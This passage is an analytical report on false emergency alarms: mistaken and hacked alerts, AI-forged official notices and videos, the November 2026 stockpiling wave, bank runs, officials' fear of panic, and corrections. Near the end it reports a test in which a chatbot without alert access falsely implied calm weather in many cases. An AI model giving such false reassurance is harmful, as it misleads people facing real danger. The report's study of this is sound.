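On phones, mistakes cause more false alarms than break-ins do. American officials have sent tens of thousands of WEA alerts, so even if there were many more errors than the famous ones, only a very small share of alerts would be false. Break-ins are a bigger part of the problem on radio and television, where the FCC says attacks occur with "disturbing frequency". Mistakes have also reached more people at once, because an authorised sender can alert a whole state, while an intruder at one radio station usually reaches only its listeners.

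The false alarms in Hawaii and Los Angeles called for clearer software, a second person to approve large alerts and a way for officials to send a correction within a minute or two. Better passwords would not have helped in either case. A fast correction is also useful after an intrusion, so it may be the best single investment for an office that can't afford all of these measures.

### Imitations of official messages

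A forger doesn't need access to any alert system. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported that a fake advisory attributed to Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, circulated on social media in late 2026. It announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, describes its state seals, agency names and invented signature.

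The state's Department of Public Safety said the document was AI-generated and had no legal force. It told people not to share the document or scan its QR code, and to check announcements through official channels. The forger may have included the code to get personal details or money, though the motive is uncertain. Someone who believed the notice might have cancelled a bonfire, but had no reason to flee.

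AI makes official notices much easier to forge, just as it makes it easier to fake pictures of damage to a particular place. Anyone can now produce a passable notice in minutes, in the right tone and without spelling mistakes. The state-by-state storm posts that Lead Stories found in September 2026 relied on the same ease.

Forged notices are easier to deny than most false reports. The governor's office knows whether it issued an advisory and can deny a fake immediately, whereas railway managers who see a picture of a broken bridge have to send someone to check. The denial still has to reach everyone who saw the forgery, and people who have stopped trusting the office may not believe it.

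False messages in wartime have had higher stakes and needed less technology. On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainians received text messages claiming that a bank's cash machines had stopped working. Ukraine's cyber police said this was false. A cyberattack disrupted the websites of banks and government departments the same day, which made the texts more believable. The texts could have started a run on the banks, but the banking system kept working.

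During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israelis received texts posing as messages from the Home Front Command, the military body that issues civil defence instructions. The authorities said the texts were fake. Some told people to stay out of bomb shelters, and anyone who obeyed would have been in danger from doing too little. People can easily write a one-line text without AI, so AI adds much less here than it does to a forged document, picture or voice.

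### The Kharg Island video

Late on Sunday 30 August 2026, President Trump posted an AI-generated video on his social network Truth Social with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" The island is Iran's main oil export terminal. Hours earlier, the United States and Iran had resumed hostilities for the first time since July. *Iran dismisses Trump's post of attack on key energy hub of Kharg* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026, Reuters) reported that there was no evidence of an attack several hours after the post.

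Trump gave no further details. Lrytas' *D. Trumpas paskelbė DI sukurtą vaizdo įrašą* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, said it was unclear whether he was threatening the island or announcing an attack in progress. The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond when Reuters contacted them outside business hours. Armed forces often refuse to discuss operations under way, so readers couldn't take the silence as a denial.

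Iran gave the fullest response. Hamid Bovard, who runs the state oil company, called Trump's posts "laughable" and said conditions on Kharg were calm, with workers repairing earlier damage. Iranian officials had good reason to play down a real strike, so his word alone would not have been enough to rule one out. But there was no other evidence of an attack, which made his account much more credible.

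Brent crude, the international benchmark, climbed more than 5% on Monday morning and passed $90 a barrel, according to International Business Times' *U.S. And Iran Trade Strikes Again. Oil Prices Soar* (2026). But the renewed fighting gave traders a better reason to buy than the fake video did, and *Oil rises to above $90 as US and Iran resume strikes* (Nagraj, 2026) linked the rise to the strikes. The video therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole increase.

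Nine days earlier, Davis and Geman (2026) had compared Brent prices in the five minutes before and after each of Trump's posts about Iran in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*. The price changes had been shrinking, which suggests that traders had learned to discount the posts. The same comparison for the Kharg post would be more informative than the overnight price change. Discounting protects traders from false claims, but it could also make them slow to react when a post is true.

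The public reaction that made the news in the United States was political anger rather than panic. Raw Story's *Impeachment calls as Trump froths at AI video of Kharg Island* (2026) described critics attacking the president over the post and calling for his impeachment. News reports identified the video as AI-made within hours, so many people saw the clip and the correction together.

AI probably mattered less in this case than who posted the video. A stranger's fake video of Kharg in flames would have been one of many. But Trump commands the forces that could have carried out the attack, so people had to consider that the attack might be real even if the video was fake. An "AI-generated" label could not have settled whether an attack had happened, and the caption alone would have raised the same question.

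## The stockpiling wave of November 2026

A real official message can also feed a false alarm. A rumour that the United States was about to lose power for 90 days took its date from the national test of the Emergency Alert System on 17 November 2026. By then Americans had already been buying extra food, water and generators for some time, and journalists were calling it panic buying. Real outages, a war, official advice, rumours and fake posts overlapped, so the order of events is the best clue to why people stocked up.

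### From "Be Ready" to the alert test

On 22 October the British government launched Be Ready, a campaign encouraging households to keep enough food, water and other supplies to manage for three days without essential services. Three days later Fox News Digital reported that the Pentagon might require major military bases in the United States to run on their own for at least 90 days, according to Lead Stories. The plan did not apply to households, but Platt (2026), in *Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked*, traced the rumour's "90 days" to it and the rumour's date to the alert test.

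The dates below come mainly from Watford (2026), *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, and Stenlund (2026), *Amerikaner bunkrar förnödenheter efter avbrott*, a Swedish report on the American sales figures.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October | Britain launches Be Ready |
| 25 October | Fox News Digital reports the 90-day plan for military bases |
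| Late October | Sales growth speeds up at the American chain Costco; tinned food sales jump at the British chain Iceland |
| 12–14 November | Microsoft's Outlook and Teams services suffer an outage |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stops all departures in the country |
| 14 November | An altered video and a false screenshot of Trump are circulating |
| 16 November | Several large banks have disruptions; CNN reports intelligence about a possible Iranian "dirty bomb" plot in Washington |
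| 17 November | Apple and the National Security Agency have disruptions; the alert test takes place and no blackout follows |
| 18–20 November | News outlets report heavy buying at Costco and Walmart |

Officials said the outages had separate technical causes. Microsoft denied that a cyberattack was responsible, and the FAA blamed a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas.

The rumour began before the flight stop. On the evening of 12 November, *FEMA y FCC frenan rumor de Electric Blackout el 17 de noviembre* (Bennett, 2026) reported a denial that a worldwide blackout would begin on the 17th. The outages looked like confirmation to believers. One Spanish-language TikTok post claimed that the blackout had already started, and cited the Microsoft failure and the grounded flights as proof. This fits Shibutani's account of rumour as improvised news.

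### The altered video and the false screenshot

On 14 November a TikTok account posted a clip in which Trump seemed to announce the blackout from the White House briefing room. PolitiFact found the original footage, from a news conference on 9 November. Trump had talked about subjects including the Iran war and Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but did not announce a blackout. The account used the clip to persuade people to buy cryptocurrency before the power went off, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises PolitiFact's findings. The account had also posted other manipulated videos of Trump, and the fact-checkers at Snopes found similar ones on Facebook and Instagram.

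AI may well have produced the clip, since voice cloning is now the easiest way to fake a president's speech, but there is no firm evidence that it did. Newsroom America calls the footage manipulated and doesn't mention AI. PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout* (2026), which republished a PolitiFact article, has the topic tag "artificial intelligence", but that doesn't establish how the clip was made. An impersonator or a patient editor could also have made it.

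The other fake was an image of a Truth Social post supposedly written by Trump. It urged Americans to store 90 days of food and water, withdraw their cash from the bank and expect internet and phone outages. Some of the wording was calm, such as "This is about being prepared, not panicking." The post also thanked a named woman for her guidance on getting prepared, so the maker may have wanted to promote her, though the motive is unclear. Lead Stories found no such message on Trump's account or in a separate archive of his posts, which might have kept a copy if he had deleted the original.

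The screenshot spread on X, Threads and Facebook, according to EconoTimes' *Viral Image Falsely Attributes Emergency Warning to Trump* (2026). An image like this can be made without AI, and there is no evidence that its maker used any. Neither the video nor the screenshot is therefore a confirmed AI fake.

### How much more people bought

Most of the American sales evidence comes from the investment firm Mizuho Securities. It estimated that Costco's comparable sales in the United States, excluding petrol, were 11–12% higher in the last week of October than a year earlier, compared with 6–7% higher in the first three weeks of the month. Mizuho said strong growth had continued into November.

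The rise in Costco's total sales was modest. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been only about 5% lower that week. Averaged over four weeks, Mizuho's ranges imply growth of between 7.25% and 8.25% for the month. That is consistent with the 8.1% Costco reported, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same sales. But the monthly figure can't confirm a late jump, because steady growth of 8.1% every week would produce the same result. A single week's growth can also look strong because the same week a year earlier was weak.

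Mizuho followed 26 larger generator models on Costco's website and found that 21 had sold out by the evening of Sunday 15 November. That suggests strong demand, but Costco may stock only a few of each model, and Stenlund does not say how many are out of stock on an ordinary Sunday.

Mizuho already recommended Costco shares, and it raised its target price for them from $1,100 to $1,150 when it described the trend. It had a commercial interest in a good story about Costco, but it also had a reason to be careful, because the company's results would soon expose a bad estimate. Some coverage made the evidence look broader than it was. MATR's *Panic at the Costco* (2026), a reposted newsletter item, says Costco itself reported a jump in purchases of rice, canned goods, water and batteries. Other accounts attribute the findings to Mizuho, so several articles about the same buying may rely on one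 source.

CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) described surging sales of generators and canned goods at Costco and Walmart, and Broderick (2026), in *Walmart shoppers stock up on water, propane amid recent disruptions*, found Walmart shoppers preparing for the unexpected. These reports support the claim that the buying went beyond Costco, but they are weak evidence of its size. Mizuho's figures for Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, were projections of extra sales, not measurements.

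In Britain, sales of tinned food at the supermarket Iceland briefly rose by 40% in late October, according to local media quoted in The Korea Times' *Global disaster misinfo fuels panic-buying at chain stores* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP. Iceland is best known for frozen food, so the jump probably started from a fairly small base. The government had also just advised people to keep food that needs no refrigeration, so some of those shoppers were following that advice.

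There is little American evidence of shortages beyond generators. Neither Stenlund nor The Korea Times mentions an injury, a fight or an arrest. Both were writing about sales, and a scuffle in one car park might have made only the local news, but they would probably have mentioned serious disorder.

Without daily sales figures, it is also impossible to tell whether official denials slowed the buying. James reported that FEMA denied any hidden emergency on 16 November, and Vice President JD Vance said the same day that Americans need not rush to store food. Broderick's report about Walmart came out on 20 November, three days after the predicted blackout failed to happen, which suggests that some people were still stocking up. Mizuho thought Costco's comparable American sales could grow by more than 10% in November, and Costco was due to report its quarterly results on 10 December.

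### What set off the buying

The outages cannot have started the stockpiling, because Mizuho dates the faster growth to the last week of October and Microsoft's services didn't fail until 12 November. KOGO's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) nevertheless attributed the October increase to the outages, and WWAY's *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026) also presented the buying as a response to them. The outages could plausibly have sustained or increased the buying in November, especially of generators.

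The fakes came too late as well. The altered video used footage from 9 November, and the earliest dated copies of both fakes are from 14 November. They may have added to the demand for generators on 15 November, but so may the halt to the country's flights on 13 November. A comparison of people who saw the fakes with people who didn't might separate the two effects, but nobody has published one.

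Official advice fits the October dates much better. Iceland's jump followed the British campaign almost at once. In the United States, the report about 90 days of supplies for military bases appeared just as Costco's growth picked up. Americans also heard about Be Ready, and Watford writes that preparedness campaigns in Britain, France and Germany left some of them unsure whether to do the same. Still, this is only a match of dates and does not show that any Costco customer had read about the Pentagon's plan.

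News of the war with Iran had been worrying people since it began in February, so by itself it can't explain why sales rose in one particular week in October. It may have made the advice more alarming. Sojin Jang, who studies emergency management at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told AFP that some preparedness announcements had come close to military speeches or conflicts, which encouraged speculation. CNN's 16 November report about a dirty bomb came too late to affect October sales but could have made people more anxious that week.

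Rumours are harder to date. Online "prepper" groups, whose members store supplies for a catastrophe, shared claims that the new guidance was a sign of world war. AFP's fact-checkers found similar stories in several languages. Australians misused a Red Cross interview as proof that their government had issued a national emergency order. Similar rumours circulated in Malaysia and South Korea, where there was no new advice to stockpile. In its headline, AFP attributed the buying to misinformation, and Mizuho named "apocalyptic concerns" on social media as a cause. Neither tested this by asking shoppers why they were buying.

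News coverage of the buying could have caused more of it. Someone who sees a report that generators are selling out has a reason to order one today, even if they don't believe the blackout will happen. Photographs of full pantries could have the same effect. National coverage of the Costco sales appeared around 17 November, so it can't have caused the earlier increase, but it could have helped keep demand high afterwards.

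### How ordinary purchases empty a shelf

Suppose a shop receives 120 packs of bottled water a day and normally sells 100, one per customer. If 30 of those customers take a second pack, the shop needs 130 and runs out before closing time, even though nobody has hoarded anything. The next customer sees an empty shelf and reasonably decides to buy two packs when the next delivery arrives.

This happened in Britain in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Grocery sales in the four weeks to 22 March were 20.6% higher than a year earlier, according to the market research company Kantar, which tracks what a large panel of households buys. Yet Kantar found that only 3% of people buying dry pasta and 6% of those buying liquid soap had taken home extraordinary quantities. Most shoppers had added a few items and visited the shops more often. Many families were also about to eat more meals at home, as schools,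 offices and restaurants closed, so part of the increase was food they would otherwise have eaten elsewhere.

Given the Kantar figures, pictures of empty shelves are poor evidence of panic. But the figures don't prove that every shopper was calm, because a frightened person may buy only one extra bag of pasta.

The shortages can still hurt people who can't afford to buy ahead or can't get to a shop until the evening. Someone who needs a generator for medical equipment may miss out because someone worried about a rumour bought it. But households have limited cupboard space, and those with a month's supply of rice will buy less of it later. Deliveries can usually catch up, unless the danger that people feared turns out to be real.

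### Bank runs

A bank run can do more lasting damage. The sociologist Robert Merton used one in 1948 to illustrate what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why sensible people may join a run in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million, keeps £10 million in cash and has lent out the rest over many years. If it had to sell all its loans this week, buyers might pay only £70 million. The bank can pay everybody if most people leave their money alone. But if they all want it at once, the bank can raise only £80 million and the last in the queue get nothing. Each customer's best choice is therefore to do what the others do, so even one who doubts a rumour may join the queue.

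Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to rush to withdraw money from a bank that might fail. The United States guarantees deposits up to $250,000 for each depositor at each insured bank, and Britain has a similar scheme with a limit of £120,000. The guarantee works less well against the fear that the November screenshot encouraged, which was that banks and phone networks would stop working. An insured customer still can't buy food with a card if payments are down. Keeping some cash is sensible in case that happens, but cash machines, like shops, hold only enough for normal demand. Neither Stenlund nor The Korea Times mentions unusual withdrawals in November, even though several banks had real disruptions.

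A false message has caused a rush to a bank before, without AI being involved. In May 2019 WhatsApp users in west London shared a claim that Metro Bank was in trouble, and customers queued at branches to empty their safe deposit boxes. The bank denied the claim and survived. It had admitted an accounting error earlier that year, which made the rumour easier to believe.

In a British study from February 2025, Say No to Disinfo, a group that works against disinformation, and the communications company Fenimore Harper showed bank customers AI-generated content suggesting that their money was unsafe. About a third said they would be "extremely likely" to move their money, and a further 27% "somewhat likely".

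These answers probably overstate what people would do. Everyone in the survey saw the false content, whereas an online rumour reaches only some of a bank's customers. Respondents also answered straight away, with no reason to ring the bank, look at the news or ask a friend, as most people do after a warning. Showing people an alarming claim and then asking about moving money also hints at the expected answer. The survey had no second group that saw a version of the same claim made without AI, so it can't show what AI adds.

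The study shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because moving money takes only a few taps on a phone. People who say they would do it may be more likely to follow through than people who say they would leave home. Even if only one in twenty of those who said they were likely to move their money did so, that would be 3% of the customers who saw the content. Whether a bank could cope would depend on how many customers that was and how much money they held. The survey is better evidence that people can imagine joining a run than that an AI fake would start one.

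### What each view gets right

People who fear mass panic can point out that false emergency messages reached a nervous public and gave advice that would have been dangerous if millions had followed it. If many people had withdrawn all their cash, they could have damaged sound banks. But this doesn't show that believing the messages made people lose control, and the buying had started before either fake appeared.

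The claim that people rarely panic holds for these shoppers. They bought tins, water and generators, and some were following advice from their own governments. This was not panic by the strict definition, and the available reports describe nobody trampling others to get a generator. But shortages can happen without anyone losing control, so this is little comfort to someone who needed a generator and found them sold out.

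The case best fits the view that fakes do damage without causing panic, though it is hard to say how much damage they did. FEMA and several senior officials spent time denying a disaster that nobody had announced. Some goods ran low in the same month that floods hit Fannin County, Georgia, but there is no evidence that a flooded household went without a generator because of the rumours. Falsehoods also weren't the only cause of the damage, since shops would probably have sold more water and batteries in a month of failing banks and grounded flights even without altered videos.

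## How officials respond, and whether the fear of panic does harm

FEMA and Vice President JD Vance answered the blackout rumour of November 2026 by telling people that no disaster was coming. Some sociologists think officials often respond much worse than this because they expect the public to panic. They may delay a warning, leave out facts that people need, or send police to control survivors who need rescuing. Researchers use the term "elite panic" for officials' exaggerated fear of public disorder and the harmful decisions it leads to.

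Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish between officials fearing that the public will panic, causing panic, and panicking themselves. They drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

Some of the withholding is routine. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, note that event stewards and building managers announce fires in code, for instance by paging an "Inspector Sands", so that the crowd won't know. The crowd then loses time it could have used to leave. Officials have also cited fear of panic after the event. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. Such explanations need some caution,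 because an official who misjudged a danger may prefer to say he was keeping people calm.

### New Orleans, 2005

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and much of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski studied two weeks of coverage in three newspapers. Reporters described armed gangs roaming the city. News organisations also carried stories, later found to be groundless, of murders and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter.

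After Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, at first made search and rescue the top priority. Within three days of the storm, according to Tierney and colleagues, she and the mayor of New Orleans had ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. Military police later searched hundreds of evacuees at the convention centre for weapons, drugs and alcohol before sending them back inside to wait for buses. By 13 September the United States had deployed more than 72,000 troops, its largest military response to a natural disaster.

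Tierney and colleagues conclude that the order to pursue looters directly affected stranded people's chances of survival. That is very plausible, but nobody has counted any deaths that resulted. The researchers called their findings preliminary and accepted that there was no solid evidence of how much looting took place. Some people did take goods from shops, including food and water they needed. The troops also helped with rescue and relief, so the size of the deployment doesn't measure the harm.

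The New Orleans case is strong evidence that false stories about survivors can pull rescuers away from them. It is weaker evidence that fear of a stampede delays warnings, because officials there were afraid of crime. Warnings and corrections can also be late for ordinary reasons, as in 2018, when Hawaii's governor didn't know his Twitter password.

### What police and safety staff believe

Drury and colleagues asked 448 people in the United Kingdom how crowds behave in emergencies and how the authorities should manage them. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

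| Statement or policy | Police (115) | Civilian safety professionals (46) | Football stewards (120) | Public (89) | Students (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Fear and rumour spread by contagion | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| The authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| Social order breaks down | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
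| Survivors wait helplessly for rescue | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Officials should use coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |

Police and civilian safety professionals were neutral about whether crowds panic, while the public, students and stewards thought they do. Stewards believed this most strongly and were the most in favour of coercion. Their views may matter most in practice, because they stand at the gates of football grounds.

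Evidence for the charge that officials hide facts is mixed. Every group opposed restricting information, the police most of all. But people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, and that belief accounted for 19% of the variation in support for doing so. Belief in civil disorder accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion, though the wording may explain part of that link. One statement about coercion began "The tendency of crowds to panic", so it was hard to agree with it without accepting that crowds panic.

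Some of the police received the questionnaire from colleagues sympathetic to the research, so they may not be typical. Jarrett (2013) points out in *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people's behaviour in emergencies* that the survey measured some of the beliefs with a single question, and that professionals might decide differently in a real emergency. For example, an officer who opposed secrecy on the questionnaire might still hesitate to tell 30,000 people that there is a fire.

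### Why officials still have to answer

Officials can reply that some falsehoods endanger people, whatever sociologists think of panic. Ryan, writing for the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR), reports that some deaths in the 2018 Kerala floods were thought to result from how people and agencies responded to falsehoods on WhatsApp. False reports of closed roads also delayed rescuers.

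In a smaller case, a man surnamed Wei invented a notice as a typhoon brought days of heavy rain to Qinzhou, in southern China. It said the whole city would lose power at 5 p.m. on 6 July 2026. China.com's *多人因捏造散布涉汛谣言被拘* (2026) reports that the notice alarmed residents and that some rushed to stock up. The power company denied the claim through official channels, and police detained Wei for seven days. This is the authorities' account, and it includes no sales figures. Even so, shoppers in a flooding city had good reason to take such a notice seriously.

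This reply doesn't conflict with the sociologists' argument that elite panic leads officials to give people less information, because officials who quickly deny a false blackout notice are giving people more.

### Corrections

University of Georgia researchers surveyed people after Hawaii's false missile alert and advised sending official messages through other channels as well as phone alerts. The university reported that corrections on social media also reached people who didn't use it, because friends passed them on. The advice is reasonable, since people look for a second source anyway, but it is based on what volunteers said they had wanted, and the survey did not compare one channel with several.

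*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted a warning more, and were more inclined to protect themselves, when the government and an AI system gave the same message. When the two disagreed, participants tended to follow the more serious warning because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people behave the same way outside the experiments, a correction on one channel may fail while an alarming message remains on another. Hawaii was in that position until officials corrected the alert on phones.

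Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood measured the effect of corrections in general in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). In experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, reading a fact-check reduced belief in a false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. That is a substantial effect, but the researchers compared people they had shown a fact-check with people who saw only the false claim. In a flood, many people who see the rumour never see the denial.

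Officials also have to say what has changed. Agencies rarely send a message when a hazard has passed, which is the starting point of *Are we safe yet*, an experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon. When agencies do send one, they often say that an alert has "expired" or been "canceled", which leaves people to work out whether the danger is over and what they can stop doing.

A hasty denial may be wrong, as the announcement in the World Trade Center's South Tower was. Officials who can't yet confirm the facts can still say what they are checking and when they will report back.

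Some agencies list their denials of rumours on a web page, as FEMA did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Helene in 2024. Such a page costs little and gives journalists something to quote, but there is little evidence of its effect on the public. Many of the people who most need the correction distrust FEMA and are unlikely to look there. An agency could test whether a page helps by surveying people in the affected area before and after it denies a particular rumour. Counting visits would mostly measure how many people already wanted to check.

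### Warning people before the fakes arrive

Officials know that old flood footage and false reports of dam collapses will circulate in the next disaster, so they can warn people in advance. Researchers call this inoculation or prebunking. Ryan reports that passive warnings, such as a video in which a spokesperson describes what to expect, cut belief in falsehoods and the sharing of them by 33%, and that active methods, such as games and workshops, cut both by 75%. The figures come from a 2022 article by Cecilie Traberg and colleagues that, judging by its title, summarises current evidence. They concern climate falsehoods, not false evacuation orders.

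Effects outside the laboratory have been much smaller. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers became about 5% better at recognising a manipulation technique. That could still be worthwhile, because advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

A more serious objection to advance warnings is that people may learn to doubt everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games in 2023 and found that players called more headlines false, including true ones, without getting better at telling true from false. Someone with that habit might dismiss a real evacuation order. Officials who give advance warnings therefore need to tell people where real orders appear as well as what fakes look like.

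Wood, Mileti and colleagues found that a complete official warning also leaves people with less to look up, but phone alerts give officials little space. PreventionWeb describes staff fitting one warning into 90 characters for some phones and 360 for others, while also writing for broadcasters and social media. Agencies can prepare most of these texts in advance, which takes some staff time but carries almost no risk of silencing anyone.

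### Labels and payments

China requires labels on AI-made content, but these can be lost when people repost it, as happened with a picture from the country's July 2026 floods. After a reservoir embankment gave way near Hengzhou, rescuers used a drone to lift trapped villagers to safety one at a time. The AI-made picture showed a drone carrying a rescuer and a villager together. Lu (2026) reports in *4人被刑拘23人受行政处罚 别让谣言干扰抢险救灾* that users kept reposting it without a label even after several news organisations had debunked it. Guo Zhilong, a law professor, said that a creator who labels an image properly is not usually liable, but someone who maliciously crops out the watermark may be.

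Content Credentials, a standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it. This can help a newsroom that receives the original file. But a screenshot loses the record, and most genuine footage of a flood comes from phones that never made one. If viewers came to treat a missing record as a sign of fakery, they would doubt many real videos.

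Platforms can also stop paying for falsehoods. In October 2023 Elon Musk, the owner of X, said that posts corrected by a Community Note would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue. Two months later, users were still copying false rescue pleas after the Noto earthquake, apparently for views. There might have been more without the rule, but many misleading posts never receive a note, and no one has measured the rule's effect on disaster posts. Removing payment carries less risk of censorship than deletion, since the post stays up and a wrongly penalised user loses only money. But it doesn't deter people who post for followers or attention, as several of those punished in China said they had.

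### Punishing rumours in China

Chinese police have gone furthest in punishing people for disaster rumours. Lu reports that on 13 July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised 25 cases, in which police had detained four people on criminal charges and given 23 others administrative penalties. Police in the eastern province of Zhejiang had dealt with 89 rumour cases by the previous afternoon. Deliberately disturbing public order with false disaster reports can bring five to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. Criminal sentences can be up to three years, or seven if the consequences are serious.

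The ministry publicised 20 more cases on 23 July. Guan (2026), in *净网：网警发20起涉汛涉灾谣言案例*, describes five people who used AI to make false videos to gain followers. One of them, in Guangdong, announced an earthquake in Chongqing, hundreds of miles away. In all five cases the police said, in almost the same words, that the videos had caused panic among some local internet users and affected flood relief, and such stock wording is poor evidence that anyone panicked.

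Some of the August cases could have misled people about what to do. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026) describes a man in Shenzhen who used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices, and another user who made false notices of school and business closures. It is reasonable to punish people for forging safety notices, and if a government did nothing about forgeries, people would have to guess which notices to obey.

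But the police also punished people who may have made an honest mistake. China.com reports the case of a man surnamed Cheng in Daye, in central China, who heard people say that a nine-year-old was still missing after a storm. He posted a video about it without checking, and about 8,000 people watched it. The claim was false, and police detained him for three days. Punishments like this give a neighbour who thinks a child is trapped a reason to keep quiet until an official confirms it.

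The law can also be used against people whose reports are true. In July, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported in *洪災畫面頻傳* that China's internet regulator and emergency ministry had ordered a nationwide clean-up of "illegal and harmful" disaster posts, citing invented reservoir collapses. The Hengzhou embankment really had failed that month. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) lists censorship of news about that breach, so the authorities were suppressing true reports of a collapse while also punishing people for false ones.

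The pattern continued after flash floods on China's border with Nepal in late August. Wu (2026) reported in *China exerts tight grip on information after floods* that police had detained or fined at least 10 people for posts questioning parts of the official account, and that the authorities updated the death toll only every few days. David Bandurski, who studies Chinese media, told NPR that censors were deleting widely shared flood videos. A foreign ministry spokesperson denied that China deletes such accounts, according to WNYC's *As Nepal identifies those killed in the floods, questions grow* (2026).

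Nobody has shown that the penalties reduced the number of false posts. The ministry publicised 25 cases, then 20, then 15, but it chose which ones to announce. Penalties probably deter some people who fake disasters for followers, since they have little to gain and are easy to trace. But if Shibutani was right that people improvise news when they can't get enough of it, deleting true reports will increase the demand for rumours.

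### AI in the emergency office

Officials have started to use the same tools as the people making fakes, sometimes against their own rules. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a band of violent wind might threaten the coast. The graphic was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the story to Laura Myers, who runs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think the practice is already widespread.

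Using AI to write alerts is attractive because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out things the public needs to know, and AI can redraft a message for each channel in seconds. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reported a study in which participants often found AI-written emergency messages more credible than human ones. In the Chinese experiments, however, people trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. The two results are compatible if people like the way AI writes but want the warning to come from a government. An agency could use AI to draft its alerts and still have an official check and sign them.

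That arrangement depends on the official actually checking. According to PreventionWeb, emergency staff tend to doubt AI at first and become more willing to use it with practice, although worries about accuracy and cultural sensitivity remain. Familiarity could make them better at spotting errors or lead them to stop looking. The Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* found that American crisis communicators were more worried about harmful consequences and British ones were more eager to experiment.

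A chatbot that answers the public directly may also not know that a warning exists. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases built from real American weather alerts. Without access to the alerts, the assistant implied that conditions were calm in 26 cases (38%). Telling it to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not help. The figure was then 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the assistant had access to the alerts, it never gave false reassurance.

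Giving the assistant access to alerts was not enough. With only a neutral instruction, it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the 32 cases where there was no alert, while more careful instructions reduced that to zero. The exact percentages are uncertain because one person labelled all the answers, using categories written after a first look at them. But a few doubtful labels could not explain the gap between 38% and none. An agency that offers a chatbot should connect it to live alerts and test it on days without alerts as well as days with them.

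AI can also help officials find rumours early. The Daily Climate's *AI tools show promise — and limits — in fighting false information during disasters* summarises a study led by Nadejda Komendantova at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The study concluded that language software can quickly scan social media and news for misleading claims, but that it can miss local meanings and fall behind new tactics, and the public may distrust it. The summary gives no error rates. Errors matter less if the software only alerts staff to a rumour, such as a burst dam, and someone then checks with the dam's operator.
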